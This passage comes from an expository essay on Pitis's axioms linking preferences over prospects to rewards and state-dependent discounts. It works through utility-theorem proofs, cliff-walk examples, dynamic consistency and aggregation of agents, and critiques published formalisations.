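Russell uses this distinction to separate two kinds of puzzle. Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite one, depends on infinite utilities, while the St. Petersburg game depends on unbounded ones. In that game, the player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins a prize worth 2ⁿ if this happens on the nth toss. Every prize is finite, but the average payout is infinite. Russell notes that continuity and the version of independence for infinitely many branches together imply bounded utilities. Pitis doesn't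 assume that version, and his prospect lotteries have only finitely many branches.

The St. Petersburg game can still occur inside a single prospect, because a prospect can include infinitely many coin tosses. Suppose an agent prefers the game to each of its prizes. Then the agent prefers any mixture of the game and the smallest prize to the second-smallest prize, however small the chance of the game, because it would do so even if a large enough finite prize replaced the game. This violates continuity. An agent that satisfies all four axioms and values the prizes at 2, 4, 8 and so on must therefore give the game a finite utility and rank it below all but finitely many of the prizes.

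Horizon continuity, one of the axioms Pitis added later, is a separate condition about following a policy for more and more steps. A walker on the cliff might assign utility 1 to staying on the high path forever and 0 to every plan that eventually leaves it. These utilities satisfy all four axioms, but the utility of dropping after n steps stays at 0 as n grows instead of approaching 1, so horizon continuity fails.

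## From the axioms to a utility for every prospect

The four axioms hold exactly when one number per prospect is enough to rank every lottery. Pitis takes this result from Kreps's textbook, where it is Theorem 5.15, and restates it for prospects without repeating the proof. It has two parts:

- Strict preference over prospect lotteries satisfies asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a function U from prospects to real numbers such that p ≻ q exactly when the expected U of p is higher than the expected U of q.
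- Another function U′ represents the same preferences in this way if and only if U′ = cU + d, for some constant c above zero and some constant d. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation.

The expected U of a lottery p is the sum of p(z)U(z) over the finitely many prospects z that p can yield, where p(z) is the probability of z.

The axioms are easy to derive for an agent who ranks lotteries by expected U. Asymmetry holds because one number can't be both higher and lower than another. Negative transitivity holds because if p's expected utility isn't higher than q's, and q's isn't higher than r's, then p's isn't higher than r's. Independence holds because mixing p and q with the same share of r multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by α, which leaves its sign unchanged. For continuity, suppose p, q and r have expected utilities of 10, 9 and −1,000. As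 the weight on p rises, the expected utility of a mixture of p and r passes through every value from −1,000 to 10, so some mixtures are above 9 and others below it, as the axiom requires.

Getting from the axioms to U is harder, because we have to construct the numbers from preferences alone. The HET Website, which covers the history of economic thought, describes the order of von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction as their great insight. They began with preferences over lotteries, derived a utility for lotteries, and only then showed that it was an average of utilities for outcomes.

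### More weight on the better lottery is better

Suppose that p ≻ r, and let m(α) be the mixture αp + (1−α)r. We need to show that m(β) ≻ m(α) whenever β > α, for example that m(0.8) ≻ m(0.4).

1. Since p ≻ r, independence lets us replace a fifth of each side with r. This gives 0.8p + 0.2r ≻ r, so m(0.8) ≻ r.
2. The lottery m(0.4) is an even mixture of m(0.8) and r, because half of 0.8 is 0.4.
3. By independence again, we can mix both sides of m(0.8) ≻ r evenly with m(0.8). The left side stays m(0.8) and the right side becomes m(0.4), so m(0.8) ≻ m(0.4).

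For other weights above zero, m(α) consists of m(β) with probability α/β and r otherwise, and the same argument works. If α is zero, the first step is enough. Independence is the only axiom we need here.

### Each lottery in between matches one mixture

Now suppose that p ≻ q ≻ r. Exactly one of the mixtures m(α) ties with q. At least one does by the exact-indifference form of continuity, which we derived earlier from Pitis's form. As the weight on p rises, the mixtures go from worse than q to better than q, and continuity guarantees a tie at the crossing point. Two different weights cannot both match q, because the two mixtures would then tie with each other by negative transitivity, but the one with more weight on p is better. If q ties with p, the matching weight is 1, and if q ties with r, it is 0.

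### The matching weight is the utility

Suppose for the moment that there is a best prospect b and a worst prospect w, with b ≻ w, and that every lottery lies between them. Each lottery p then ties with exactly one mixture of b and w. Let U(p) be the weight on b in that mixture. Parsert and Kaliszyk, in *Towards Formal Foundations for Game Theory*, call this weight the calibration probability.

These weights rank lotteries correctly. If U(p) is higher than U(q), then p's matching mixture gives b more weight, so it is better than q's. Since p and q tie with their matching mixtures, p ≻ q. If U(p) = U(q), p and q tie with the same mixture and hence with each other.

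The weights also average in the right way. This depends on the fact, which follows from the four axioms, that ties survive mixing. Suppose that p ties with an 80 percent chance of b and q with a 50 percent chance, with w otherwise. In an even mixture of p and q, we can replace each lottery with its matching mixture. The result gives b with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65, so U(½p + ½q) = 0.65, the average of 0.8 and 0.5. In general,

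U(αp + (1−α)q) = αU(p) + (1−α)U(q).

A function with this property is linear. A lottery over three prospects is a mixture of one prospect with a lottery over the other two, so applying the formula twice gives its utility as the average of the three prospects' utilities. The same method works for any finite number of prospects. If the agent has no strict preferences, U can be any constant function.

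### When there is no best or worst prospect

With finitely many prospects, the ordering axioms guarantee a best and a worst one, possibly with ties. Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* starts from a finite set of prizes for this reason. But even the cliff walk has infinitely many prospects. There may be no best plan for when to descend, because a walker who enjoys looking forward to the descent might always prefer to wait one more step on the high path, but dislike never descending at all.

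We can still set the scale with any two prospects b ≻ w, by giving b the value 1 and w the value 0. Prospects between them get their matching weights as before. For prospects outside this range, we use matchings the other way round:

- If p is better than b, then b ties with a mixture that gives p with some probability α and w otherwise. Linearity requires 1 = αU(p), so U(p) = 1/α. If a 25 percent chance of p is as good as b, p has a utility of 4.
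- If p is worse than w, then w ties with a mixture that gives b with some probability α and p otherwise. Now 0 = α + (1−α)U(p), so U(p) = −α/(1−α).

These formulas involve only p, b and w, so the other prospects don't affect the result. To check that the numbers rank any two lotteries correctly, we list the prospects that either lottery can yield and add b and w. This list is finite, so it has a best and a worst member, and the earlier construction gives a linear utility for all lotteries over it. If we rescale that utility so that b gets 1 and w gets 0, it agrees with the formulas. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also prove the theorem in two stages, first with a best and a worst element and then without them.

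### Two numbers are free and the rest are fixed

Suppose that U and V both represent the same preferences by expected value. Take b ≻ w, and let p be a prospect that ties with αb + (1−α)w. Lotteries that tie must have equal expected values under both functions, so

U(p) = αU(b) + (1−α)U(w) and V(p) = αV(b) + (1−α)V(w).

Both functions therefore place p the same fraction of the way from w to b. Let c = (V(b) − V(w)) / (U(b) − U(w)), which is positive because b has a higher value than w under both functions, and let d = V(w) − cU(w). Then V(p) = cU(p) + d. For a prospect outside the range from w to b, the same reasoning applies with b or w as the middle prospect. Conversely, replacing U by cU + d turns every expected value x into cx + d, which preserves all comparisons.

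Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, illustrates this with three holidays. Paris has a utility of 1, Rome 0.7 and a remote village 0. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 gives 5, 3.8 and 1. The paper mistakenly lists 3.5 for Rome, which changes the preferences. Rome would then be as good as a 62.5 percent chance of Paris and otherwise the village, rather than a 70 percent chance.

### The utilities of the cliff walk

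Pitis gives staying on the low path forever a utility of 100 and staying on the middle path forever a utility of 0. Two of the utilities can be chosen freely, so these choices only set the scale. The designer finds the utility of each other walk by judging what chance of "low forever", with "middle forever" otherwise, would be exactly as good as that walk.

For "high forever", Pitis's utility of 50 corresponds to an even chance, since ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. The other walks in his example work in the same way:

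| Walk | Matching chance of low forever | Utility U | Rescaled, 0.3U − 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low forever | 100% | 100 | 20 |
| Start on middle, drop to low at once | 80% | 80 | 14 |
| Start on middle, stay one more step, drop to low | 70% | 70 | 11 |
| Start on high, drop to middle, then to low | 70% | 70 | 11 |
| Start on high, stay one more step, then make the same descent | 60% | 60 | 8 |
| High forever | 50% | 50 | 5 |
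| Middle forever | 0% | 0 | −10 |

These answers imply others, which we can use to check the designer's consistency. For example, we could ask which mixture of "middle, then low" (80) and "high forever" (50) is as good as "high, then middle, then low" (70). The answer must be a two-in-three chance of the first, because ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 50 = 70. A designer who says "an even chance" has either made a mistake in one of the answers or violated one of the axioms.

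A walk that is worse than "middle forever" also has a place on the scale, with a negative utility. Suppose the designer particularly dislikes dropping from the high path to the middle and staying there forever. If "middle forever" is as good as a 1/11 chance of "low forever" and a 10/11 chance of this walk, the walk has a utility of −10, since 1/11 × 100 + 10/11 × (−10) = 0.

The theorem treats each walk as a single item, regardless of its steps. One extra step on the high path lowers the utility of the descent from 70 to 60, but the four axioms don't restrict how two extra steps would change it. The designer could have chosen any other seven numbers and still satisfied the axioms.

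### What the numbers mean

The last two columns of the table represent the same preferences, so any difference between them comes from the choice of scale. "Middle forever" has a utility of 0 in one column and −10 in the other, so a utility of zero doesn't mark a neutral prospect and a negative utility doesn't mark a bad one. "Middle, then low" has 1.6 times the utility of "high forever" in one column and 2.8 times in the other, so it makes no sense to call it 1.6 times as good.

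Ratios of differences are the same in both columns. On one scale, moving from "middle, then low" up to "low forever" gains 20, and moving down to "high forever" loses 30. On the other, the gain is 6 and the loss is 9, so the ratio is 2 to 3 on both. This ratio determines which risks the designer would take. A designer who has "middle, then low" should exchange it for a gamble between "low forever" and "high forever" only if the chance of "low forever" is above 60 percent, where the expected gain equals the expected loss.

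A utility with this property is cardinal. An ordinal utility gives only the order of the prospects, so any transformation that preserves the order gives another valid ordinal utility. Squaring the numbers in the U column leaves the walks in the same order, but "high forever" then has 2,500 and an even gamble between "low forever" and "middle forever" averages 5,000. The designer was indifferent between the two, so the squares do not represent the designer's preferences over gambles.

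The constants c and d must also be the same for every prospect, because changing the scale for one starting state alone would alter the designer's preferences between gambles over starting positions.

A utility combines how good a prospect seems to a person with that person's attitude to risk, so it doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels. Suppose we could measure how good each walk seems to a designer, from 0 for "middle forever" to 1 for "low forever". One designer puts "high forever" at 0.5 and ranks gambles by their average goodness. Another puts it at 0.25, but dislikes risk and ranks gambles by the average square root of goodness. Since √0.25 = 0.5, both are indifferent between "high forever" and an even gamble between the other two walks, so both give "high forever" a utility of 50. Choices between gambles therefore cannot separate how good a prospect seems from the person's attitude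 to risk.

For similar reasons, we can't use these numbers alone to compare people. Someone who cares a great deal about the walk and someone who hardly cares could have identical tables. To add Alice's utilities to Bob's, we would first have to decide how a unit on her scale compares with a unit on his.

We choose utilities to fit the designer's preferences, so it is also a mistake to say that the designer prefers "low forever" because it has a utility of 100.

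### Where the proof fails without each axiom

Without asymmetry, an agent could have both p ≻ r and r ≻ p. Independence would then imply that shifting weight toward either prospect improves a mixture of p and r, so the weights could not measure value.

Negative transitivity ensures that only one weight matches. Without it, many can match, as with the household robot that ranks outcomes by dominance. A mixture of (3, 3) and (0, 0) with weight α on (3, 3) is worth 3α to each of Alice and Bob. It beats (1, 2) if α is at least ⅔ and loses to it if α is at most ⅓. At every weight in between, the robot has no preference, so in Pitis's notation (1, 2) ties with all of these mixtures, even though the robot prefers those with more weight on (3, 3).

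If independence fails, putting more weight on the better of two lotteries may not make the mixture better. Suppose the mother in Machina's example slightly prefers giving the treat to Abigail rather than Benjamin, but prefers a coin toss to either. Raising Abigail's chance from zero then makes the lottery better up to some point and worse after that, so two different weights can be equally good.

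People with the common-ratio pattern can have a unique matching weight for each prize and still violate independence. In the earlier example, a person prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million. So if they are indifferent between the $1 million and some chance of $3 million, that chance is above one half. Substituting it into a two-in-three chance of $1 million gives more than a one-in-three chance of $3 million. But the person prefers even a one-in-three chance of $3 million to the two-in-three chance of $1 million. The substitution therefore breaks the tie, and the person's matching weights don't average as utilities must.

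Without continuity, there may be no matching weight. Someone may prefer a fresh loaf to yesterday's bread but refuse any risk of death to get it. For that person, no gamble between the fresh loaf and death is exactly as good as yesterday's bread. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* mentions military strategy as another possible case, in which a commander should risk all supplies to conserve manpower and risk nearly everything to win the war.

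### Machine-checked proofs

Two published versions of the theorem have computer-checked proofs. Li's 2025 version uses the proof assistant Lean 4. Li takes weak preference as primitive, assumes a finite set of outcomes, and adds a separate axiom that mixing preserves ties, which follows from Pitis's axioms. The proof follows much the same route as the one above, assigning utility 1 to the best outcome, 0 to the worst, and the matching weights to those in between.

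The continuity axiom in Li's paper is too strong. It applies whenever p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, so q can be p itself, and then some mixture of p and r must be strictly better than p. But independence makes p strictly better than every such mixture, as Li proves in the paper's first claim. The axioms as printed therefore hold only for an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries, and a constant utility represents that agent's preferences.

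Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of axioms, but this doesn't guarantee that any interesting preferences satisfy them. Li also checks that preferences based on a utility function satisfy independence. The same check on the printed continuity axiom would fail for every nonconstant utility function. Pitis's version avoids the problem by requiring p ≻ q ≻ r. Adopting that condition and handling the cases where q ties with p or r separately would probably repair Li's proof.

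Parsert and Kaliszyk had already published a proof in another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018). It has almost 2,400 lines and more than 120 lemmas, and covers both directions of the equivalence. Their continuity axiom requires only that a lottery ranked between two others be exactly as good as some mixture of those two. The weight in the mixture may be 0 or 1, so ordinary expected utility preferences satisfy the axiom.

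Parsert and Kaliszyk also assume finitely many outcomes. They note that the theorem holds for infinite sets too, but that nobody had formalised that case. Pitis needs the infinite case, which requires only the short additional argument given above for when there is no best or worst prospect.

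## From utility to reward

The four static axioms give every prospect a utility, but they don't connect the utility of a course of action to the utility of its later stages. On the cliff walk, Pitis gives a walker on the middle path 80 for dropping to the low path at once and 0 for staying in the middle forever. For a walker still on the high path, the designer could value "drop to the middle, then stay there" at 90 and "drop to the middle, then to low" at 70. The four axioms allow this, but the walker would drop to the middle path planning to stay there, then change its mind on arrival.

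### Dynamic consistency

Dynamic consistency rules this out. Write aΠ for the policy that takes action a first and then follows Π, and s′ for the random state that follows a in s. The axiom is

(s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) exactly when (s′, Π) ≻ (s′, Ω).

Because s′ is random, the second comparison is between two lotteries over prospects. The agent must rank plans for the rest of the process in the same order before the action and just after it.

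"Just after" means before the agent learns where the action has led. In the earlier example, an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. Policy Π is worth 10 from X and 0 from Y, and policy Ω is worth 4 from X and 5 from Y. Π has the higher average, so the agent prefers it just after acting and must also prefer it before acting. If the agent then finds itself in Y, it will prefer Ω. The axiom allows this change because the agent has learned where the action led.

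Haskell uses a version that compares plans state by state. If one plan is at least as good as another after every possible next state, it must be at least as good beforehand. That version does not apply to Π and Ω, because each is better in one of the two states. Pitis's axiom does apply, because his utilities at X and Y share a scale and so have a meaningful average.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) calls an agent time-consistent if the plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal at every later decision. Pitis's axiom is stronger because it also covers plans that the agent would never choose. He needs this because a reward has to account for the utilities of bad plans as well as good ones. He defends the axiom by arguing that without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences, we could infer little about an agent's future behaviour from its past behaviour.

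### The Bellman relation

We can now derive a reward and a discount for each action.

1. Fix a state s and an action a. Every plan Π for what comes next has a value before the action, U(s, aΠ), and an average value after it, E[U(s′, Π)].
2. By dynamic consistency, the two values rank all plans in the same order.
3. Plans can be random mixtures of other plans, and both values of a mixture are averages of the values of its parts. Both are therefore expected utility representations of the same preferences.
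4. By the uniqueness part of the expected utility theorem, one is a positive affine transformation of the other. So there are numbers R and Γ, with Γ above zero, that turn the later value into the earlier one for every plan.
5. R and Γ may be different for another state or action, but they do not depend on Π.

The result is

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)].

This has the form of the ordinary Bellman equation, except that the discount Γ can vary with the state and the action. The proof does not use horizon continuity and does not guarantee that Γ is less than 1.

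Economists have known since Robert Strotz's work that varying discount rates can make people abandon their plans. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that when discount rates vary with time, today's best plan can look worse tomorrow, even without new information. Γ avoids this problem because it depends on the action, not the length of the delay. The walker applies the same discount to a step along the middle path whether it is the next step or the tenth.

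#### Why lotteries over plans matter

Step 3 is easy to overlook. Suppose action a always leads from s to a room with three exits, each of which leads to its own final state. There are three plans for after the action, one for each exit:

| Plan | Value after the action | Value before the action |
|---|---|---|
| First exit | 0 | 0 |
| Second exit | 1 | 1 |
| Third exit | 2 | 5 |

Both columns rank the plans in the same order, but no single choice of R and Γ relates them. The first two rows require R = 0 and Γ = 1, which would make the third plan worth 2 before the action instead of 5.

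The disagreement shows up in a lottery over plans that gives a 40 percent chance of the third exit and otherwise the first. The agent prefers this lottery to the second exit before the action, when the lottery is worth 2, but prefers the second exit after the action, when the lottery is worth 0.8. If dynamic consistency covers lotteries, it rules out this reversal.

It does cover them in the 2019 paper, where policies can choose at random. The version Pitis stated in 2026 is limited to deterministic policies and has the gap noted earlier, because the room with three exits satisfies it but has no Bellman relation.

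### Finding R and Γ from the utilities

To find the discount for an action, we compare two plans that follow it. R is the same for both, so it cancels:

Γ(s, a) = [U(s, aΠ) − U(s, aΩ)] / [E U(s′, Π) − E U(s′, Ω)].

The numerator is the difference between the plans before the action, and the denominator is the difference after it. Once we have Γ, the Bellman relation for either plan gives R.

HH is a step along the high path. Continuing with "high forever" is worth 50 both before and after the step, because the whole walk is then also "high forever". Continuing with the descent to the low path is worth 70 after the step and 60 before it. So Γ = (60 − 50)/(70 − 50) = 0.5, and R = 50 − 0.5 × 50 = 25. MM is a step along the middle path. Continuing with "middle forever" is worth 0 both before and after the step, and continuing with "drop to low" is worth 80 after it and 70 before it, so Γ = 70/80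 = 0.875 and R = 0.

The listed utilities don't determine the other three actions. Pitis gives one set of values that fits and notes that it is not unique:

| Action | R | Γ | Determined by the listed utilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| MM | 0 | 0.875 | Yes |
| HM | −2 | 0.9 | No, because the list includes only one walk that begins this way |
| ML | −10 | 0.9 | No, because only one continuation exists |
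| LL | 10 | 0.9 | No, because only one continuation exists |

One more judgment would determine R and Γ for HM. Pitis's values imply that "drop to the middle, then stay there" is worth −2 + 0.9 × 0 = −2. If a designer who particularly dislikes this walk gave it −10 instead, Γ would be (70 + 10)/80 = 1 and R would be −10. No further judgment would determine R and Γ for ML or LL, because a walker on the low path can only stay there. For LL, we know only that R + 100Γ = 100, which allows both R = 10 with Γ = 0.9 and R = 50 with Γ = 0.5.

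When the utilities determine R and Γ, they also determine the utilities of longer walks. The four static axioms allow any utility for a walk with two extra steps on the high path before the descent, but the Bellman relation requires it to be 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 55. With a third extra step, the utility is 52.5. On the middle path, a walk with two extra steps before the drop has utility 0.875 × 70 = 61.25.

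The ratio for HH or MM compares utilities at a single state, so we could find it from gambles between plans from that state. The ratio for HM compares utilities on the high path with utilities on the middle path. If we doubled every utility on the middle path and left the others unchanged, Γ for HM would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, but the ranking of plans from each state would stay the same. The size of a discount between different states therefore depends on the comparisons across states that Pitis defends with his imaginary starting choice.

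### What a change of scale does to rewards

Replacing U by cU + d leaves every preference and every Γ as it was, because Γ is a ratio of differences. To find the new reward, substitute the new utilities into the Bellman relation:

R′(s, a) = cR(s, a) + (1 − Γ(s, a))d.

Rescaling the cliff utilities to 0.3U − 10 changes the reward for HH to 0.3 × 25 − 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. "High forever" is then worth 2.5/(1 − 0.5) = 5, which matches its rescaled utility. The reward for MM changes from 0 to −1.25.

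With a fixed discount, shifting the utility scale adds the same amount to every reward. When Γ varies, the amount is larger for actions with a lower Γ, so the shift can change which of two actions has the higher reward. On Pitis's scale, HH has a reward of 25 and LL has 10. If we subtract 100 from every utility, HH has −25 and LL has 0. So a higher reward alone doesn't show that a step along the high path is better in itself than a step along the low path.

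The same rule appears in an older economic model. *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1983) studies preferences over lotteries whose prizes are infinite streams of consumption. The utility of consuming c now and receiving stream y afterwards is v(c) + B(c)U(y), where v acts as a reward and B as a discount. Epstein proves that any two such representations of the same preferences have the same B, while v can change in the way described here.

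### Why no fixed discount factor fits

Suppose that an MDP with the three cliff states and a fixed discount factor γ reproduces the utilities of the walks that end on the low path. One extra step on the middle path before the drop must turn 80 into 70, and one extra step on the high path before the descent must turn 70 into 60:

- R(MM) = 70 − 80γ
- R(HH) = 60 − 70γ

A walker who repeats either step forever collects its reward divided by 1 − γ. The difference between the two endless walks is therefore

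V(middle forever) − V(high forever) = (10 − 10γ)/(1 − γ) = 10.

This holds for every γ in [0, 1). With γ = 0.9, for example, "middle forever" is worth −20 and "high forever" −30, whereas the designer gave them values of 0 and 50. Every fixed discount factor places "middle forever" 10 above "high forever", when it should be 50 below.

The extra step lowers the value by 10 on each path, but it delays something worth 80 on the middle path and 70 on the high path. A fixed γ reduces the larger amount by more, so the MDP needs a higher reward for the middle path to compensate, and a walker who stays there forever collects that higher reward at every step. The variable discount avoids this because the two steps can discount what follows by different amounts.

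A constant discount requires a further condition on preferences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Koopmans derived a constant discount from impatience and stationarity, the condition that preferences depend on relative delays and not on dates. In Epstein's setting with uncertainty, the discount can still vary with consumption under stationarity. Epstein obtains a constant discount by also assuming that preferences between lotteries over the first two periods' consumption do not depend on later consumption.

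That is a strong condition. Suppose one action has a reward of 5 and a discount of 0.5, another has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.9, and both lead to the same state. If what follows is worth 10, the first action is better, 10 to 9. If what follows is worth 20, the second is better, 18 to 15. An agent may reasonably care more about protecting its future when that future is better. With a fixed discount factor, the first action would be better however good the future was.

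### Horizon continuity

The Bellman relation connects one step to the next, but it doesn't guarantee that the rewards along an endless walk add up to the walk's utility. The designer described earlier gave "high forever" a utility of 1 and every plan that eventually leaves the high path a utility of 0. For HH, the ratio gives Γ = (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, so R = 0. The Bellman relation holds, but the rewards along the high path sum to 0 rather than 1.

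Horizon continuity excludes such cases by requiring that U(s, Π_nΩ) approach U(s, Π) as n grows, where Π_nΩ is the policy that follows Π for n steps and Ω after that. Pitis's cliff utilities satisfy this condition. Staying high for one, two and three steps before the descent gives utilities of 60, 55 and 52.5, which approach the 50 of "high forever". The influence of the descent halves with each additional step because Γ = 0.5.

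The axiom also helps show that an agent doesn't need memory to act optimally. Suppose Π is at least as good as every other policy from every state.

1. After the first step, starting Π again from the beginning is at least as good as continuing with the rest of Π, because Π is optimal from wherever the agent now is.
2. By dynamic consistency, the agent can therefore apply Π's first rule, apply it again at the next step, and lose nothing. The same holds for any number of repetitions.
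3. By horizon continuity, applying the first rule forever is also optimal.

The first rule depends only on the current state, so the resulting policy is stationary.

Pitis also uses the axiom to prove that, if there are finitely many states, the weight on the distant future shrinks to zero under every stationary policy. The theorem also assumes that if we list each policy's utilities from every state, weighted sums of these lists can produce any list of numbers. This assumption is not quite enough. The cliff utilities satisfy it, but R = −100 and Γ = 2 also fit the low path, since −100 + 2 × 100 = 100. With those values the weight on the future doubles at every step, although no preference has changed. The proof requires the same condition to hold for the differences between the lists, and on the low path every difference is zero. In practice, the designer can choose a Γ below 1 wherever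 the utilities don't determine it, as Pitis does.

### Discounts above 1

Horizon continuity limits the discount over the long run, so Γ can be above 1 for some actions. Pitis illustrates this with a variant of the cliff walk in which the high path is slippery. A walker who tries to stay on it slides down to the middle path half the time. The reward for HH is still 25, but its discount is now 1.2. Consider a walker who always tries to stay high and, after slipping, drops to the low path at once, which is worth 80 from the middle. If X is the utility of this policy,

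X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80) = 73 + 0.6X,

so X = 182.5. The discounted rewards of a walker who never slipped would grow without limit, but the chance of not slipping halves at each step. The combined factor is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 per step, which is below 1.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* describes a similar condition in economics. John Stachurski and Junnan Zhang let the discount factor depend on the state and require only that it be below 1 on average in the long run.

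Problems arise when the agent can repeat such an action at will. Pitis (2026) describes a process with a single state and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, while the risky action has a reward of −25 and a discount of 2. The best policy always chooses the safe action and is worth 20. Taking the risky action once before switching permanently to the safe one gives −25 + 2 × 20 = 15. Taking it twice gives 5, three times gives −15 and four times gives −55. The value falls without limit as the number of risky steps grows, so horizon continuity fails. A softmax policy always gives the risky action some probability, and if β is below about 0.38, the Bellman equation with the entropy bonus has no finite solution.

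#### An argument for a bound of 1

R. F. Meyer and Epstein derived the same kind of recursion as Pitis but concluded that the discount can't exceed 1. Their argument holds only if every trajectory has a utility, these utilities lie within fixed bounds, and the agent prefers some trajectories to others.

1. Take two trajectories whose utilities differ by 1, and suppose some action has a discount of 1.2.
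2. Put that action in front of both. The rewards cancel, and the difference becomes 1.2.
3. Put the action in front 20 times, and the difference becomes 1.2²⁰, or about 38.
4. With enough repetitions the difference exceeds any bound, so the discount can't be above 1.

Epstein obtains a discount strictly below 1 by assuming that utility is continuous in a sense that makes the distant future insignificant. The difference must therefore shrink towards zero as the number of repetitions grows.

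We can also interpret his result as a preference about delay. Suppose stream y is better than stream y′, and the agent must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives either y now or y′ after one period of ordinary consumption. The second gives either y′ now or y after the same delay. With a discount below 1, the agent prefers the first toss, which delays the worse stream. With a discount above 1, it would prefer the second.

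Pitis replies that the argument depends on repeating an action arbitrarily often. Such repetition makes sense for consumption, because someone can consume the same amount in every period. In a decision process, the environment may not allow it, and then he sees no reason to ask the agent for a preference. He adds that his framework gives trajectories only a derived value, the sum of their discounted rewards, which need not converge. Even if every plausible trajectory had to have a bounded utility, Γ could still be above 1.

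The slippery path supports only part of this reply. The walk that never slips has probability zero, but a walk that slips after 50 steps has positive probability, as does one that slips after 500, and the discounted rewards of such walks have no upper limit. Anyone who wants bounded utilities for all plausible trajectories can therefore reject the example. An action that the agent can take only once makes a better case for discounts above 1. The drop from the high path to the middle could have Γ = 1.2 and R = −26, which still gives −26 + 1.2 × 80 = 70. This discount can't compound because the agent never climbs back up. The Meyer–Epstein bound is persuasive for actions that an agent can repeat indefinitely in the same state, where horizon continuity already gives nearly the same result.

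### The optimizing MDP

A fixed discount factor can't reproduce all the designer's utilities, but it can reproduce those that matter to an agent that acts optimally. Let U* be the utility under an optimal policy. Pitis proves that for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward function gives an MDP whose optimal values equal the optimal utilities:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E[U*(s′)].

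He calls the result the optimizing MDP. On the cliff, the best policy is to descend as fast as possible, which is worth 70 from the high path, 80 from the middle and 100 from the low path. With γ = 0.9, the reward is −3 for HH, −2 for HM, −2 for MM, −10 for ML and 10 for LL. An agent that maximises these rewards descends at once, as the designer wants. Observing optimal behaviour can't tell us whether the preferences behind it have a fixed discount, because some MDP always explains that behaviour.

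An agent that hasn't found the best policy can be led astray. Imagine one that has not yet discovered the drop from the middle path to the low path. From the high path, it chooses between staying there forever and dropping to the middle forever:

| Walk from the high path | Value in the optimizing MDP | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stay high forever | −30 | 50 |
| Drop to the middle, then stay there | −20 | −2 |

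The agent drops to the middle, which the designer considers much worse. Choosing another γ doesn't help, since the difference between the two values is 10 for every γ.

For finitely many states, Pitis derives a formula that relates the designer's loss to the agent's shortfall in the MDP. When the agent repeats one action in one state forever, it reduces to

U* − U = (1 − γ)/(1 − Γ) × (V* − V).

With γ = 0.9, "high forever" and "middle forever" both fall 100 short of the best value in the MDP. To get the loss in utility, we multiply this shortfall by 0.1/0.5 for the high path, which gives 20, and by 0.1/0.125 for the middle path, which gives 80. An agent with no shortfall in the MDP loses no utility, but a smaller shortfall does not guarantee a smaller loss. Pitis considers this potentially serious, because general-purpose objectives may be so complex that no agent ever finds the optimal policy.

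### Combining agents with different discounts

A designer may want one machine to serve several people whose preferences each satisfy the axioms. In 2023, Pitis proved that this is generally impossible if the people discount the future differently and the machine's preferences must satisfy the same axioms.

The agent that chooses daily between work and play, for example, violates dynamic consistency. Each of its two objectives is an ordinary MDP, with a discount of 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Suppose the agent plays today and compares two plans that start tomorrow. "Play once, then work" has a higher value than "work forever" when evaluated tomorrow (3.20 to 3.00), but a lower value when evaluated today with the day of play included (3.18 to 3.20).

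The ratio for Γ shows the source of the conflict. Consider these plans from tomorrow on:

| Plan from tomorrow | Total from play | Total from work |
|---|---|---|
| Play once, then work | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Even chance of playing forever or working forever | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% chance of playing forever, otherwise working forever | 0.1 | 2.7 |

The first two plans differ only in work, by 1.2. Viewed from today, with a day of play first, the difference is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the combined agent needs Γ = 0.9 for today's action. The first and third plans differ only in play, by 0.4. Viewed the same way, this difference is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the agent needs Γ = 0.5 for the same action.

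A theorem by Harsanyi leaves little alternative to adding up the two objectives. If the combined preferences satisfy the four static axioms, and the combined agent is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then its utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. Pitis also assumes that every individual's weight is nonzero and that the method must work for any individual preferences that satisfy the axioms. He can then find pairs of plans, like those in the table, between which only one individual has a preference. Each pair forces the combined discount to equal that individual's, so all the individual discounts must be equal. If they are, the conflict disappears and we can add up the rewards.

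Pitis's solution is the same one that let the procrastinating agent keep to its plan. After each action, we multiply each individual's weight by that individual's discount, and the state has to include the current weights. This method doesn't determine the combined discount, because without comparisons across histories we can rescale the utilities after each history.

Pitis himself doubts that dynamic consistency is a good rule over long periods, because it lets the first day's preferences control every later day. If the days stand for generations, people today would have to carry out their ancestors' plans even though they no longer share their ancestors' preferences. He proposes "historical discounting", which gradually moves the weights back towards those of the present. A number η sets how slowly this happens, and η = 1 restores full dynamic consistency.

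In his test, the agent's taste shifts over the first ten days from daily play to occasional play. With η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. With η = 0, it plays for the first five days and then settles into playing every tenth day, which is worth 2.635.

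## How the set differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's and from later ones

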